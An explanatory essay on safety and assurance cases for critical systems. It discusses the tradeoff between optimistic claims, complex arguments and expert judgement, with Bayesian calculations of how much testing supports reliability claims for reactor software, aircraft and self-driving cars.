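# Optimistic claims, complex arguments and expert judgement: a tradeoff in assurance cases

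## What an assurance case is and where the tradeoff arises

An assurance case is a documented argument, resting on evidence, that a system has a stated property. When the property is safety, engineers call the argument a safety case. A company usually writes one before a system goes into service and gives it to whoever decides whether the system may operate, often a regulator. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024) lists the car industry, rail signalling, nuclear power, defence, and oil and gas among the fields whose standards or regulations require assurance cases.

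The older method of assurance was a list of things to do. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, gives the example of DO-178C, the guidelines for software on commercial aircraft, which set 71 objectives for the most critical software but give no explicit rationale for why meeting them is enough. An assurance case has to supply that rationale. Assurance cases suit new kinds of system that have no proven list yet, and they put the reasoning in writing so that others can challenge it.

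### Claim, evidence and argument

In one example, a computer monitors a nuclear reactor's temperatures and pressures, and when they leave the safe range it drops the control rods to stop the reaction. Each such occasion is called a demand. The plant's designers can tolerate at most one failure in 1,000 demands, or a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 10⁻³ or less. The claim of the safety case is that the computer's pfd is no more than 10⁻³.

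The evidence consists of recorded facts, such as a log of tests, a mathematical proof that the program matches its specification, an analysis of how often the circuit boards fail, and records of how the team developed the software. The argument has to connect these facts to the claim. Rushby describes it as a hierarchy of steps, each of which justifies one local claim from evidence or from smaller claims below it. Even a good step usually falls short of proof, giving strong support but leaving some doubt.

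One of the shortest arguments for the shutdown computer is based on a test in which it responded correctly to all 4,600 simulated demands. A computer with a true pfd of exactly 10⁻³ would do that only about 1% of the time (0.999⁴⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 0.01), so the pfd is very probably below 10⁻³.

Besides the arithmetic, which is the easy part, the argument depends on two assumptions. The simulated demands must resemble the ones a real reactor would produce, and the test oracle (the program or person that marked each response as correct) must have marked them properly. If an inspector points out that the simulator never produced a slow pressure leak, she has found a defeater, which is a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step of an argument. The company might answer it with more tests, or with a second argument leg (a separate line of argument for the same claim) that starts from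 the proof and doesn't depend on the simulator.

### A strong claim and a trustworthy case

A claim is more optimistic if it sets a lower failure rate or covers a wider range of safe use. Suppose the company would rather claim a failure rate of 10⁻⁴ than 10⁻³. To support 10⁻³, it could give the regulator the short argument from testing. To support 10⁻⁴, it would add the proof, the circuit board analysis, the development records and a senior engineer's opinion that all this together justifies a failure rate ten times lower.

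The second document makes the stronger claim, which may be true, but the regulator has less reason to rely on it. She can check the first document by doing some arithmetic and closely examining two assumptions, but she has no way to check the factor of ten. The trustworthiness of a case is how much reason a decision maker has to rely on it being right, and this can fall as the claim gets stronger.

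Confidence is the probability a person gives to a claim being true, and doubt is one minus that probability. *Confidence* (Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright, 2007) separates uncertainty about how the system will behave, which a pfd expresses, from uncertainty about the assessment that produced the pfd. British nuclear regulation already had a principle that the failure rate in a claim should be as low as reasonably practicable. A study group that included two of the three researchers wanted a similar principle that people should be as confident as reasonably practicable that the claim is true, but nobody had adopted it by 2007.

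An assessor can write "99% confident" under either of the two documents, so whether a case is trustworthy depends on the grounds for that confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, describe the purpose of a case as "justifiable confidence" in its top claim, where "justifiable" distinguishes trustworthiness from mere conviction. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest making a weaker claim when the grounds are weak. Where an argument rests mainly on compliance with a standard and on expert judgement, they would discount the claim heavily, for example by two safety integrity levels. Each level covers a factor of ten in pfd, so a claim of 10⁻⁴ would become 10⁻².

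One tradeoff between claim and confidence follows from logic. Any computer with a probability of failure on demand below 10⁻⁴ also has one below 10⁻³, so nobody can consistently be more confident in the stronger claim than in the weaker one on the same evidence. A second tradeoff, which is open to dispute, arises when engineers add evidence to regain the confidence lost by making the stronger claim.

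### Strigini's argument

Lorenzo Strigini, who worked on software reliability at City University in London, described that tradeoff in *Formalism and judgement in assurance cases*, a position paper for a workshop in Florence in June 2004. He starts by observing that the parts of a case are rarely equally sound. The raw evidence tends to be in better order than the arguments, which are harder to do well. Recording test results properly takes effort and commitment but no new science.

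Some arguments are simple, like the calculation from 4,600 clean tests, but this calculation becomes impractical as the claim gets stronger. A pfd of 10⁻⁴ needs about 46,000 clean demands, and a pfd of 10⁻⁹ needs 4.6 billion. A proof that a program matches its specification leaves out whether the specification is right. Strigini argued that, for the most demanding claims, each available kind of evidence is usually insufficient even when none of it points to a problem.

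Strigini and Bev Littlewood had already argued this in a paper submitted in 1990, about aircraft equipment whose failure probability had to be below 10⁻⁹ per hour. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) found the basic message still valid. Combining different kinds of evidence allowed stronger claims, but these were still too weak for some real applications, often by several orders of magnitude. Cheap computing had made enormous simulated test runs feasible, and the main doubts were now about whether to trust the test equipment and the oracle, which judges whether each output is correct. They also denied having set a universal limit, since what people can credibly claim depends on the system and the evidence they can collect about it. For a simple shutdown computer with a required failure probability of 10⁻³, testing alone might be enough, and the tradeoff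 would hardly arise.

A more demanding claim requires the regulator to consider many kinds of evidence together. The company has usually paid for all of them and, Strigini wrote, will want them to contribute something to the claim. People find it hard to accept that a case built on all the evidence they collected may be no stronger than one built on part of it. Strigini offered no data for this point about how organisations behave, but it is plausible. He and other researchers had expressed a similar hope in *Assessing Dependability of Safety Critical Systems using Diverse Evidence* (Fenton, Littlewood and colleagues, 1998), which worked from the hypothesis that assessment could improve if assessors incorporated multiple types of evidence.

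Extra evidence can also be useful without supporting a stronger claim. The 2004 paper recommended spreading the evidence over separate argument legs to protect against a hidden flaw in any one of them. In workshop slides, Strigini (2025) defended regulators who ask for evidence that looks superfluous given a claim of 10⁻⁷. That evidence can support a fallback claim of 10⁻⁴, which limits the initial risk if the main argument turns out to be wrong. So he objects specifically to using extra evidence to strengthen the headline claim.

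That use is difficult because it is often unclear how much weight each piece of evidence deserves. A regulator has to judge how much confidence to draw from the way a team developed its software, how much a year of successful test operation adds, and how much to subtract because future conditions are uncertain. Strigini argued that quite often no sound scientific knowledge connects such evidence to the property in question. His example was compliance with IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related computer systems. Seven years later, Littlewood and Strigini called it "astonishing" that the community depending on that standard still had not agreed on what compliance entitles anyone to claim.

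One way to fill the gap between the evidence and the claim is an elaborate argument, with a place for every document and an assumption wherever scientific knowledge is missing. But nobody may understand the whole argument. Strigini described how people split a large model into manageable parts and involuntarily add assumptions that change its meaning, or use a quantity that two parts share in subtly inconsistent ways. Large arguments do occur in practice. Diemert and colleagues refer to an industrial case with roughly 500 nodes, which are the boxes in a diagram of the argument.

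Expert judgement can fill the gap too. Strigini uses the term for accepting a statement because a qualified person, or a consensus of qualified people, holds it, without a detailed argument that others can check. The expert may supply a single number in place of missing data, such as the probability of one type of failure. Or the expert may review all the evidence and judge the system safe enough, so that the opinion replaces the argument. Errors in such an opinion are hard to find because there are no steps to inspect. Strigini also expected problems later on, because managers cannot challenge knowledge that only the technical experts have, and may end up more confident in an analysis than the people who produced it. An early opinion may then act as an anchor, so that people revise it too slowly when experience contradicts it.

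### Why judgement moves to easier questions

According to Strigini, even a good case contains some judgement. Somebody has to accept that 0.999 to the power of 4,600 is about 0.01, and that the simulated demands resemble real ones. If every such acceptance needed its own argument, and every premise of that argument needed another, nobody would ever finish a case. A rigorous author can spell out the hard parts, such as the realism of the simulator, and rely on direct judgement for the arithmetic. The case then still relies on judgement, but on questions where people can trust it. Some statements will satisfy one reader while another wants an argument.

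An assurance case therefore serves largely to redirect judgement, and Strigini doubted that it did so in practice. In his experience, people openly invoked expert judgement to support statements about hard issues, which is the reverse of what the method requires. Later work also relies on judgement. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, write that human judgement is required to check the evidence, the assumptions and the justification for each reasoning step. *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (2015) describes building a safety case as a way to make expert judgement explicit. By Strigini's definition, a judgement made fully explicit becomes an argument, and the remaining judgement is whether to accept its premises.

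He accepted that some experts have proved routinely good judges, but complained that cases seldom include a reason to trust the particular expert on the particular question. *Engineering judgement in reliability and safety and its limits*, an earlier survey (Strigini, 1996), explains when such a reason could exist. The expert must have seen enough similar problems, learned the right answers to them, and had information relevant to the answer.

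When failures are rare, experts get little feedback on whether their judgements were right. An expert might assess twenty products over a career, judge each very unlikely to cause an accident, and have seen no accidents so far. Strigini called this no great validation. If each product had a 1% chance of an accident over that period, there would still be an 82% chance of seeing none. The record therefore barely distinguishes a correct estimate of one in a million from one that is 10,000 times too low.

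The same survey suggests that experience supports pessimistic judgements better than optimistic ones. An expert who predicts that a system will miss a very high reliability target has probably seen projects miss such targets. To have similar grounds for predicting success at 10⁻⁹ per hour, the expert would need to have seen similar products that convincingly achieved it, and it's hard to see how anyone could have. If no one has, expert judgement is least dependable for optimistic claims, which need it most.

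### The tradeoff as five propositions

Strigini's main remedy was to replace intuitive judgement with formal argument where possible. A formal argument uses a mathematical notation, either logical or probabilistic, so that people or programs can check or calculate its steps by rule. He had worked with Bayesian belief networks (BBNs), which are graphs of uncertain quantities with probability tables. A program uses them to calculate how evidence should change belief. He reported that small BBNs had helped him and others clarify and debug their reasoning, but warned that people misread BBNs, build them too large and rely on results they know to be weak.

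His conclusion compresses all this into a few sentences, which come apart into five propositions:

1. Using more of the available evidence to support a more optimistic claim makes the argument more complex, or more dependent on expert judgement, or both.
2. Complexity tends to make a case less trustworthy.
3. Dependence on expert judgement tends to make a case less trustworthy.
4. Explicit and formal arguments help with both problems, but with diminishing returns.
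5. Formality can bring new problems of its own.

The propositions can fail separately. The one about extra evidence concerns adding different kinds of evidence. Increasing the number of tests from 4,600 to 46,000 adds a great deal of evidence without lengthening the argument, but adding a proof to the tests means someone has to explain how the two combine. A simple, well-founded rule for combining them would refute the proposition for that pair.

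The effect of an argument's complexity is hard to test because difficult systems tend to get long assurance cases. If long cases turned out wrong more often, the cause might be their length or the difficulty of making those systems safe. A fair comparison would keep the claim and the system the same and vary only the argument. Extra steps may also remove a larger error than they introduce, as when an author adds a sub-argument about how realistic the simulator is. The proposition about judgement should hold least where experts have a track record that can be checked. Testing for diminishing returns requires at least three degrees of formality, because comparing formal with informal arguments can show only whether formality helps, not whether each increase helps less than the last.

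A person could accept all five and still want more evidence in the case. Strigini didn't say where the balance in the tradeoff lies.

The document was a position paper based on his own experience with safety-critical systems, and it often used "I believe" and "it seems". It ended by calling for empirical research on how people build assurance cases, how often the cases prove accurate, which mistakes matter, and which methods prevent them.

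### What different kinds of evidence can show

Mathematical models can show what follows from stated assumptions. In one family of models, conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor specifies only the few prior beliefs they can defend and assumes the worst case about everything else. A model can show that extra evidence may lower confidence. One worked example of this is enough to refute the idea that more evidence always helps, but a model cannot show how often it happens in real cases.

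Experiments on judgement test people on questions with known answers. They bear directly on whether judgement deserves trust and whether a better way of asking improves it. Their results are hard to apply to a 10⁻⁹ claim, because there is no known answer to check it against. Strigini made modest and defensible use of such experiments, as counterexamples to a general trust in intuition.

Anyone who audits finished arguments can count their flaws and examine whether long arguments contain more of them or whether formal checking would have caught them. A flaw may still be harmless, since a badly argued claim can be true. Strigini made the corresponding point that engineers build very dependable systems for which nobody could have written a convincing argument in advance.

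A good trial of the formal remedy, calculating confidence, would compare the results with how often the claims turned out true, or at least check that the calculated confidence changes sensibly when the evidence changes. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* reports that proponents seldom use controlled experiments or historical study, and instead present an illustrative example with a plausible result. An example chosen by a method's inventor is weak evidence that other people can rely on the method.

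Diemert and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners from their own professional networks. All 19 relied on review by colleagues or independent reviewers, and 13 had a negative opinion of numerical confidence methods, though only two had used one on a real system. One participant's organisation had written a safety case for every release of its product, then started looking systematically for reasons to doubt them and found about 25 problems it had missed. This is testimony from one company, but it shows that an organisation can go through a case several times without finding its flaws.

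Industrial cases and accident inquiries are the most realistic sources because they trace evidence, argument and decision through to what happened. However, there are few of them, and investigators read them knowing the outcome. Readers of safety cases for new AI systems can see how much complexity and judgement went into them, but there is little operating history for checking whether the cases were right.

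The most direct test would be a record of how often accepted cases proved wrong, along with each argument's length and reliance on judgement. Strigini later led the Centre for Software Reliability's *UnCoDe 'UNcertainty and COnfidence in safety arguments'*, a project from 2010 to 2013 on how experts communicate uncertainty when regulators approve complex systems. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024) were still calling for a track record. They told a safety conference that the field should study history to learn roughly how much to doubt "proved" safety claims, for each kind of system and claim. Diemert and colleagues note that researchers rarely obtain a complete assurance case, because real ones often contain intellectual property and details of the remaining risks, which companies have reasons to withhold.

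## Mathematical models of how strong a claim the evidence allows

Anyone can check a calculation of how strong a claim the evidence allows, even though companies can withhold their safety cases. The simplest such calculation is for the reactor shutdown computer after it has responded correctly to every simulated demand.

### Testing without failures

Suppose the regulator knows nothing about the computer before the tests and treats every pfd between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Statisticians call this a uniform prior. A prior describes what someone believes before seeing the evidence. If the true pfd is p and the demands are independent, the computer passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating beliefs, weights each possible p by that probability. After n clean tests, the regulator's confidence that the pfd is below a bound b is

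1 − (1 − b)ⁿ⁺¹

For b = 0.001 and 99% confidence, 0.999ⁿ⁺¹ must be no more than 0.01, so the smallest possible n is 4,602. Littlewood and Wright (1997) calculated this figure in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* after discussions about a real reactor protection system. Classical statistics, which uses no prior, requires 4,603.

The number of tests is roughly 4.6 divided by the bound, so it grows in proportion to the strength of the claim:

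| Claim, at 99% confidence | Failure-free demands | Time at one demand per second |
|---|---|---|
| pfd below 10⁻³ | 4,602 | 77 minutes |
| pfd below 10⁻⁴ | 46,049 | 13 hours |
| pfd below 10⁻⁹ | about 4.6 billion | 146 years |

Raising confidence in a claim takes far fewer extra tests than strengthening the claim. A company needs 4,602 tests for 99% confidence in 10⁻³ and 6,904, half as many again, for 99.9%. The same 4,602 tests give 37% confidence in 10⁻⁴ and less than 0.001% in 10⁻⁹.

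If the computer fails a test, the company will fix the fault and may offer to take the same test again. Littlewood and Wright showed that a regulator who accepts this offer can be too generous, because an early failure is evidence against both the computer and the people who built it. A company that keeps retaking a 4,602-demand test will also pass eventually, even with a bad product. Under the uniform prior, one failure raises the total number of demands required to 6,635, including those before the failure. If the computer fails on the 1,000th demand, the repaired version has to pass 5,635 more, which is more than the original test required. If it fails on the 4,602nd, the repaired version has to pass only 2,033 more. This analysis assumes that the repair didn't introduce a new fault.

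Littlewood and Wright also warned against treating 99% confidence in 10⁻³ as if the pfd were 10⁻³. There is a 1% chance that the pfd is higher, and the confidence bound alone does not show how much higher. If it could be anything up to 1, the average pfd might be as high as 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 1, or about 0.011, eleven times the claimed bound. The uniform prior gives a far lower average of about 0.0002, but only because it includes an assumption about how the remaining 1% is distributed, which the regulator may have no reason to believe.

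### Ultra-high dependability

Flight controls operate continuously, so engineers state their reliability per hour. The civil aviation limit of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour has a reasonable basis. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of one such failure from a single system in 30 years, and each aircraft has many systems.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated the probability that software which has run for t₀ hours without failing will survive another t hours. For an observer with no prior knowledge, that probability is t₀ / (t₀ + t), so the software has an even chance of surviving another t₀ hours. An even chance of surviving another billion hours would therefore require a billion hours of failure-free running, or about 114,000 years.

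Running many copies shortens the wait, but not by enough to finish before the first aircraft carries passengers. An observer who wants a strong claim from a short test has to rely on prior belief for the rest. In one example, an observer who wants a median time to failure of a million hours but will test for only a thousand essentially has to believe in the million hours before the test starts.

Littlewood and Strigini then looked for something that could justify such a belief. A company might point out that its development method has always worked. If the method has succeeded all n times it was used, and nobody had any prior view of it, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1) / (n + 2). Ten successes give 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance that the next product misses its target. Reaching 99% takes 98 successes on projects similar enough to count. Littlewood and Strigini found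 no accepted measure of how similar two software projects are.

Debugging doesn't close the gap either. In test data from a command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, from 6,380 to 74,364 time units, but the estimated mean time to failure grew only 3.6-fold, from 289 to 1,054. Engineers first find and remove the faults that cause frequent failures. Each later fault takes longer to find, and removing it improves reliability less.

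Littlewood and Strigini expected only a modest gain from combining a good development record with a long test without failures. The record gives a moderately strong prior belief, and a feasible test adds only a little to it.

They suggested designing the surrounding system so that nobody has to make the extreme claim. Under draft guidance for British nuclear inspectors, a plant's safety analysis should never assume a pfd better than 10⁻⁴ for safety-critical software, which forces designers to add separate safety mechanisms. Some projects have still required extreme claims. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini reported that the protection system of the UK EPR, a reactor proposed for Britain, needed a pfd no worse than 10⁻⁹, a hundred times stricter than the figure for a comparable system twenty years earlier.

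### Counting miles for self-driving cars

Human drivers in the United States caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they do at least as well. The calculation treats each mile like one demand on the shutdown computer. For 95% confidence, the rule of thumb is to divide 3.0 by the bound on the death rate, which gives 275 million miles without a death. In his 2021 slides, *Trustworthy quantitative arguments for the safety of AVs*, Strigini converts this to 12.5 years of continuous driving by 100 cars at 25 miles per hour.

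The distance grows quickly if people die during the test or if the question is more precise. Showing with 95% confidence that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers takes about 5 billion miles. Estimating their fatality rate to within 20% takes 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same 100 cars, as the engineering news site GlobalSpec reported. Young (2020) objected in *Automated Driving System Safety* that RAND, Mobileye and Volvo had all used the Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection doesn't affect the figure of 275 million miles, because that comes directly from the probability of seeing no deaths.

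The distance driverless cars had actually driven looked small compared with these targets. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) reported that the driverless car company Waymo had driven more than 20 million autonomous miles on public roads. Human drivers would cause about 0.2 deaths on average over that distance, so a fleet exactly as dangerous would have an 80% chance of causing none. Even after 100 million miles, such a fleet would have a one in three chance of causing no deaths.

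Less serious crashes provide evidence sooner. In 2013, there were about 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles driven on American roads, some 70 times the number of deaths. Around 4 million injury-free miles would therefore support the corresponding claim about injuries. That result would not support a claim about deaths, because a car that avoids most ordinary collisions could still have a rare design fault that kills.

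People on a mailing list for safety engineers were still arguing about the RAND figures in December 2025. Derek Jones called the 400 years "just silly" and asked why anyone would assume only 100 cars. A fleet of 100,000, each driving for an hour a day on 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that RAND had asked whether to allow mass operation, not whether a large fleet already on the road has proved safe enough. Accident statistics can show that most types of airliner turned out very safe, but an authority certifying a new type needs to know whether it is one of the rare exceptions.

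Both men have a point. Large fleets do settle the question faster, but collecting the evidence with 100,000 cars exposes the public to the risk being measured. An assurance case written before the decision to deploy them has to rely on something besides mileage.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Engineers already know something about a car before it goes on the road, because they have simulated it, tested it on closed tracks and often fitted a safety monitor, a simpler separate system that detects danger and stops the car. Bayes' theorem can take account of this knowledge through the prior, but the prior must give a probability for every possible failure rate.

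Engineers rarely have grounds for specifying a prior distribution in so much detail. The usual advice is to pick a standard curve, but Strigini complained in his slides that engineers must then pretend to know more than they do. A uniform prior, for example, assigns a 99.9% probability to a pfd above 0.001, though it may seem to assume very little. Data from a test with many failures soon outweigh such assumptions, but the assumptions can determine the result when a test produces no failures.

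Under conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor instead defends one limited statement. In the road-testing study by Zhao and colleagues, the statement is that the car meets an engineering goal ε with probability θ. In their example, ε is 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ deaths per mile, one hundredth of the rate for human drivers, and θ is 90%. To defend the 90%, the assessor would ideally find out what share of similar systems, verified in similar ways, turned out to have no safety faults after long use.

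Infinitely many priors agree with that statement, and the method looks for the one that leads to the least confidence after n clean miles. The claim to support is that the car is no worse than human drivers, or p = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. The worst case comes from two choices:

- The 90% sits exactly at the goal ε. A better car would be even more likely to produce a clean record, so the clean record would count for more.
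- The remaining 10% sits just above p. Such a car fails the claim by the smallest possible margin, which makes it as hard as possible to tell from a car that meets the claim.

Bayes' theorem then gives a confidence of at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

In terms of odds, an assessor with 90% prior confidence in the claim starts at 9 to 1 and wants 95% confidence, or 19 to 1, so the clean miles have to multiply the odds by about 2.1. That takes 69 million miles, about a quarter of RAND's 275 million. An assessor with only 10% prior confidence starts at 1 to 9, so the clean miles have to multiply the odds by 171, which takes 476 million miles.

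The saving in the 69 million case is smaller than it looks, because anyone who is 90% confident in the engineering goal must already be at least 90% confident in the weaker claim. The 69 million miles only raise that confidence from 90% to 95%. Experiments are needed to find out whether engineers can make such judgements accurately.

The method also limits how strong the claim can be. However far the car drives without a death, the assessor gets no guaranteed confidence in a rate below ε, because nothing in the prior belief supports one. A company that wants to claim a lower rate has to defend a stronger belief beforehand.

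The result changes sharply if people die during the test. Zhao and colleagues considered a test with 43 deaths and a claim that the car is 20% safer than human drivers. Supporting that claim takes about 5 billion miles with the RAND method, 6.4 billion with a uniform prior, and 79 billion with their own method at 90% prior confidence. The prior belief that the car is a hundred times safer helps little once people have died at close to the human rate.

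Software updates also make the claim harder to support, because the old version drove the miles. Suppose the old version has driven the 69 million miles and the assessor is 99% sure that the new one is at least as safe. The new version then needs another 19 million clean miles to support the same claim. If the assessor is only 80% sure, the new version needs about 170 million. That is far more than the old version needed, because the assessor was 90% confident that the old version met its engineering goal but is less confident that the new version is at least as safe as the old.

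A prior that is conservative for one question can be optimistic for another. When assessors calculate their confidence that a car's failure rate is below a bound, the most conservative prior places their doubt just above the bound, where failure-free miles do the least to reduce it. When they calculate the average failure rate, placing the doubt much higher makes the result worse, because higher rates raise the average more. Zhao and colleagues warn that using the worst case from one calculation in the other gives results that are too favourable.

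### Extending operation in stages

A company that can't show a car will be safe for its whole life may still be able to show that the car will probably be safe for another year. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) develops this idea into a method for deciding how fast to expand a fleet. The method calculates the probability of completing a given amount of future operation without a mishap, rather than a failure rate.

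In the simplest version, the assessor justifies a probability that the system has no fault that could cause a mishap. This suits simple machines in controlled places, such as a driverless truck in a mine. In the worst case, the remaining probability falls on a failure rate low enough that the system would probably have operated safely so far, but high enough that it may not get through the next stage. If the assessor starts out 90% confident that there is no such fault, a fleet that has operated safely for any period has at least a 94% chance of operating safely for a further period five times as long.

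The prior confidence needed for a 95% chance of no mishap depends on how far ahead the company wants to go:

| Next stage, as a multiple of safe operation so far | Prior confidence needed |
|---|---|
| 0.04 | 7% |
| 0.2 | 50% |
| 1 | 82% |
| 5 | 92% |
| 100 | 95% |

Claims that go only a small step beyond past experience require very little prior belief. For a claim that covers a hundred times past experience, the assessor needs as much confidence at the start as at the end, so the safe operation adds practically nothing to that confidence. Littlewood and Strigini reached the same result for aircraft in 1993.

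A company might run one vehicle for a year, then five for another year, and then thirty. In an example from Bishop and colleagues, five vehicles operate for two years, and then a factory starts adding ten a month. At that point the operator can be 95% confident of only about 10 more months without a mishap, because the growing fleet accumulates vehicle-months so quickly. Adding three a month for the first year and ten a month after that keeps the figure above 15 months. Under the 92% prior assumed here, the chance of a mishap over all stages can't exceed 8%, however long the fleet runs.

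The method depends on the vehicles and their surroundings staying the same, or at least not getting worse, which is hard to guarantee for cars that receive frequent updates. A single mishap also invalidates the argument, because it proves that the system had a fault. Nobody could seriously claim a failure rate of zero for ordinary cars in traffic, so Bishop and colleagues recommend this version only for the cars' early operation.

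### When a stronger claim makes the bound worse

The same three researchers later reduced the problem to one line. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, consider a system that has just received approval. The safety case claims a pfd of at most qL, and the claim is true with probability pL. If it's false, because of a wrong assumption or an overlooked hazard, the pfd is still no higher than qH. The expected pfd at the next demand is then at most

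pL × qL + (1 − pL) × qH

With a claim of 10⁻⁹, 99% confidence and a qH of 10⁻³, the result is about 10⁻⁵, which is ten thousand times worse than the claim. Nearly all of that figure comes from the 1% chance that the claim is wrong.

The formula makes it possible to put numbers on Strigini's tradeoff. Suppose a company has a simple argument for a pfd of one in a million and 99% confidence in it, and that even a faulty system would fail at most once in 10,000 demands. The company considers strengthening the claim to one in a billion. All the contributions below are in failures per million demands:

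| Claim (qL) | Confidence (pL) | Contribution if the claim is true | Contribution if it is false | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.99 |
| One in a billion | 0.99 | 0.001 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One in a billion | 0.97 | 0.001 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

Making the claim a thousand times stronger only halves the bound, even if confidence stays at 99%. If the stronger claim requires a more complex argument and confidence drops to 97%, the bound rises to one and a half times its original value. The break-even point is about 98%, so the stronger claim improves the bound only if the company loses less than about one percentage point of confidence.

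The drop from 99% to 97% is an assumption. The formula shows that a small increase in error would cancel the benefit, but it can't show that complex arguments are wrong more often. The formula for development records suggests how hard such an increase would be to notice. Starting from ignorance, 32 successes in a row support about 97% confidence and 98 support 99%, so a company would need dozens of similar past cases to tell 97% from 99%.

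The result also depends on how high the pfd could be if the claim is false. If it could never exceed one in 100,000, perhaps because a separate safety system limits the damage, the simple argument gives a bound of 1.09 per million and the complex one gives 0.30 per million. In that case the company should make the stronger claim, even at 97% confidence.

The regulator in the original example can also keep most of the benefit. When the claim of one in a billion fails, the claim of one in a million may still hold, and the simple argument for it is still available. Suppose she has 97% confidence in the stronger claim and still has 99% in the weaker one. She can then assign 97% to a pfd of one in a billion, 2% to one in a million and 1% to one in 10,000, which gives a bound of 1.02 per million. This is almost as good as making the stronger claim with no loss of confidence.

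Bishop and colleagues recommend a chain of fallback claims for this reason. The harm comes from replacing a simple argument with a complex one, or from merging the two so that they can't be separated. A company can avoid most of this harm by keeping the simple argument intact when it adds evidence.

These figures are limits on what a cautious person can rule out, not the real failure rate, which the safety case doesn't change. The limits improve as the system operates safely. A very high qH becomes unbelievable after a few thousand demands without an accident, which lowers the worst case. But the improvement can be slow. With 80% confidence in a claim of 10⁻⁵, it takes about 1,000 accident-free demands before the bound on the expected pfd falls to 10⁻⁴.

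### The cost of being conservative

A regulator who always plans for the worst case may keep a useful system off the market. If driverless cars would save lives, some of those lives are lost in every year spent collecting evidence. In a RAND study that Strigini cites in his slides, Kalra and David Groves estimated that introducing driverless cars soon, when they would cut deaths by 10%, would save more lives over 30 years than waiting until they would cut deaths by 90%.

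The worst-case figures can be too pessimistic to use. If an assessor defends only a bound of 10⁻³ and never improves on it, Bishop and colleagues' own cautious calculation would still treat the system as failing once in 1,000 demands, even after a billion demands without a mishap. They call such a prediction neither useful nor credible, and say that the assessor has to keep collecting other evidence to justify a better starting belief.

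Worst-case bounds are also a poor way to choose between two options when they are applied to only one. If driverless cars are kept off the road, people are left with human drivers, whose death rate is well known and not low. A regulator who compares the worst plausible driverless car with the average human driver biases the comparison in favour of the human.

But the RAND estimate assumes cars that are 10% safer, and nobody could verify that before releasing them, because the method that gave 5 billion miles for a 20% improvement gives about 22 billion for 10%. A government could reasonably go ahead without that proof because the cars are probably safer and it can withdraw them if they aren't. It would be accepting a risk, and a safety case that claimed more than its evidence supports would hide that. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini similarly suggested setting a less strict requirement for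 critical software in its first years of operation, and openly treating the choice as a political one about acceptable risk.

Operating in stages reduces the drawbacks of caution, since the first cars can start work on fairly weak evidence. But it doesn't settle who should bear the risk. As Strigini pointed out in the 2025 exchange, early adoption transfers risk between current and future road users, and the people who share the road with the first fleet may not be the ones who benefit.

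## Mathematical models of adding evidence and steps

A company that strengthens its claim from one in a million to one in a billion can end up worse off if its confidence falls from 99% to 97%. A few extra steps in the argument could cause that fall. If an argument has 1% doubt and the engineers add two steps that must also hold, each with 1% doubt, the total doubt can reach 3%.

### Arguments that need every part to hold

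Most assurance cases break the top claim down into subclaims and need all of them. Suppose the case for the reactor shutdown computer has fifty. The simulator is realistic, the test oracle marks responses correctly, the sensors match the drawings, and so on. The engineers have 1% doubt about each. One false subclaim is enough to break the argument, and the chance of that is at most the sum of the separate chances:

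total doubt ≤ d₁ + d₂ + … + d₅₀ = 50 × 1% = 50%

This bound holds however the subclaims are related. The doubt reaches 50% only if no two subclaims could be false together. If they are independent, so that the engineers would learn nothing about the others from finding one false, the doubt is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39.5%. If the only thing that could make any of them false is a single misunderstanding that would make all fifty false, the doubt is 1%.

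To guarantee a total doubt of no more than 1%, the engineers would have to reduce the average doubt to 0.02%, or one in 5,000. Few people could defend a judgement that precise about whether a simulator is realistic.

In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) advise against using this sum as a general method, though they once recommended it, because the calculated confidence drops at every level of the argument, almost regardless of what the argument is. They now use different formulas for different kinds of step.

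The sum can be too pessimistic because a false subclaim breaks the argument but may leave the claim true. For example, the computer may respond correctly to a slow pressure leak even if the simulator never produced one. The subclaims may also cover different situations. If each of the fifty covers one equally common type of demand, there is only a 1% chance that the subclaim covering the next demand is false. The chance that at least one of the fifty is false can still be as high as 50%, so the company has to be clear about which probability it is claiming.

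Sometimes an argument needs only one of its subclaims to be true. Three subclaims with doubts of 10%, 15% and 20% leave up to 45% doubt if the argument needs all of them, but only 0.3% if any one is enough and the subclaims are independent.

The number of written steps is also a poor measure of doubt. A one-line argument from 4,600 clean tests depends on the simulator and the oracle even if it doesn't mention them. If an author replaces one step that has 10% doubt with ten steps that have 1% each, the bound on total doubt is still 10%. The bound grows when the new steps add conditions that the old argument didn't need, which can easily happen when a company adds a new kind of evidence to reach a stronger claim.

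### Separate legs for the same claim

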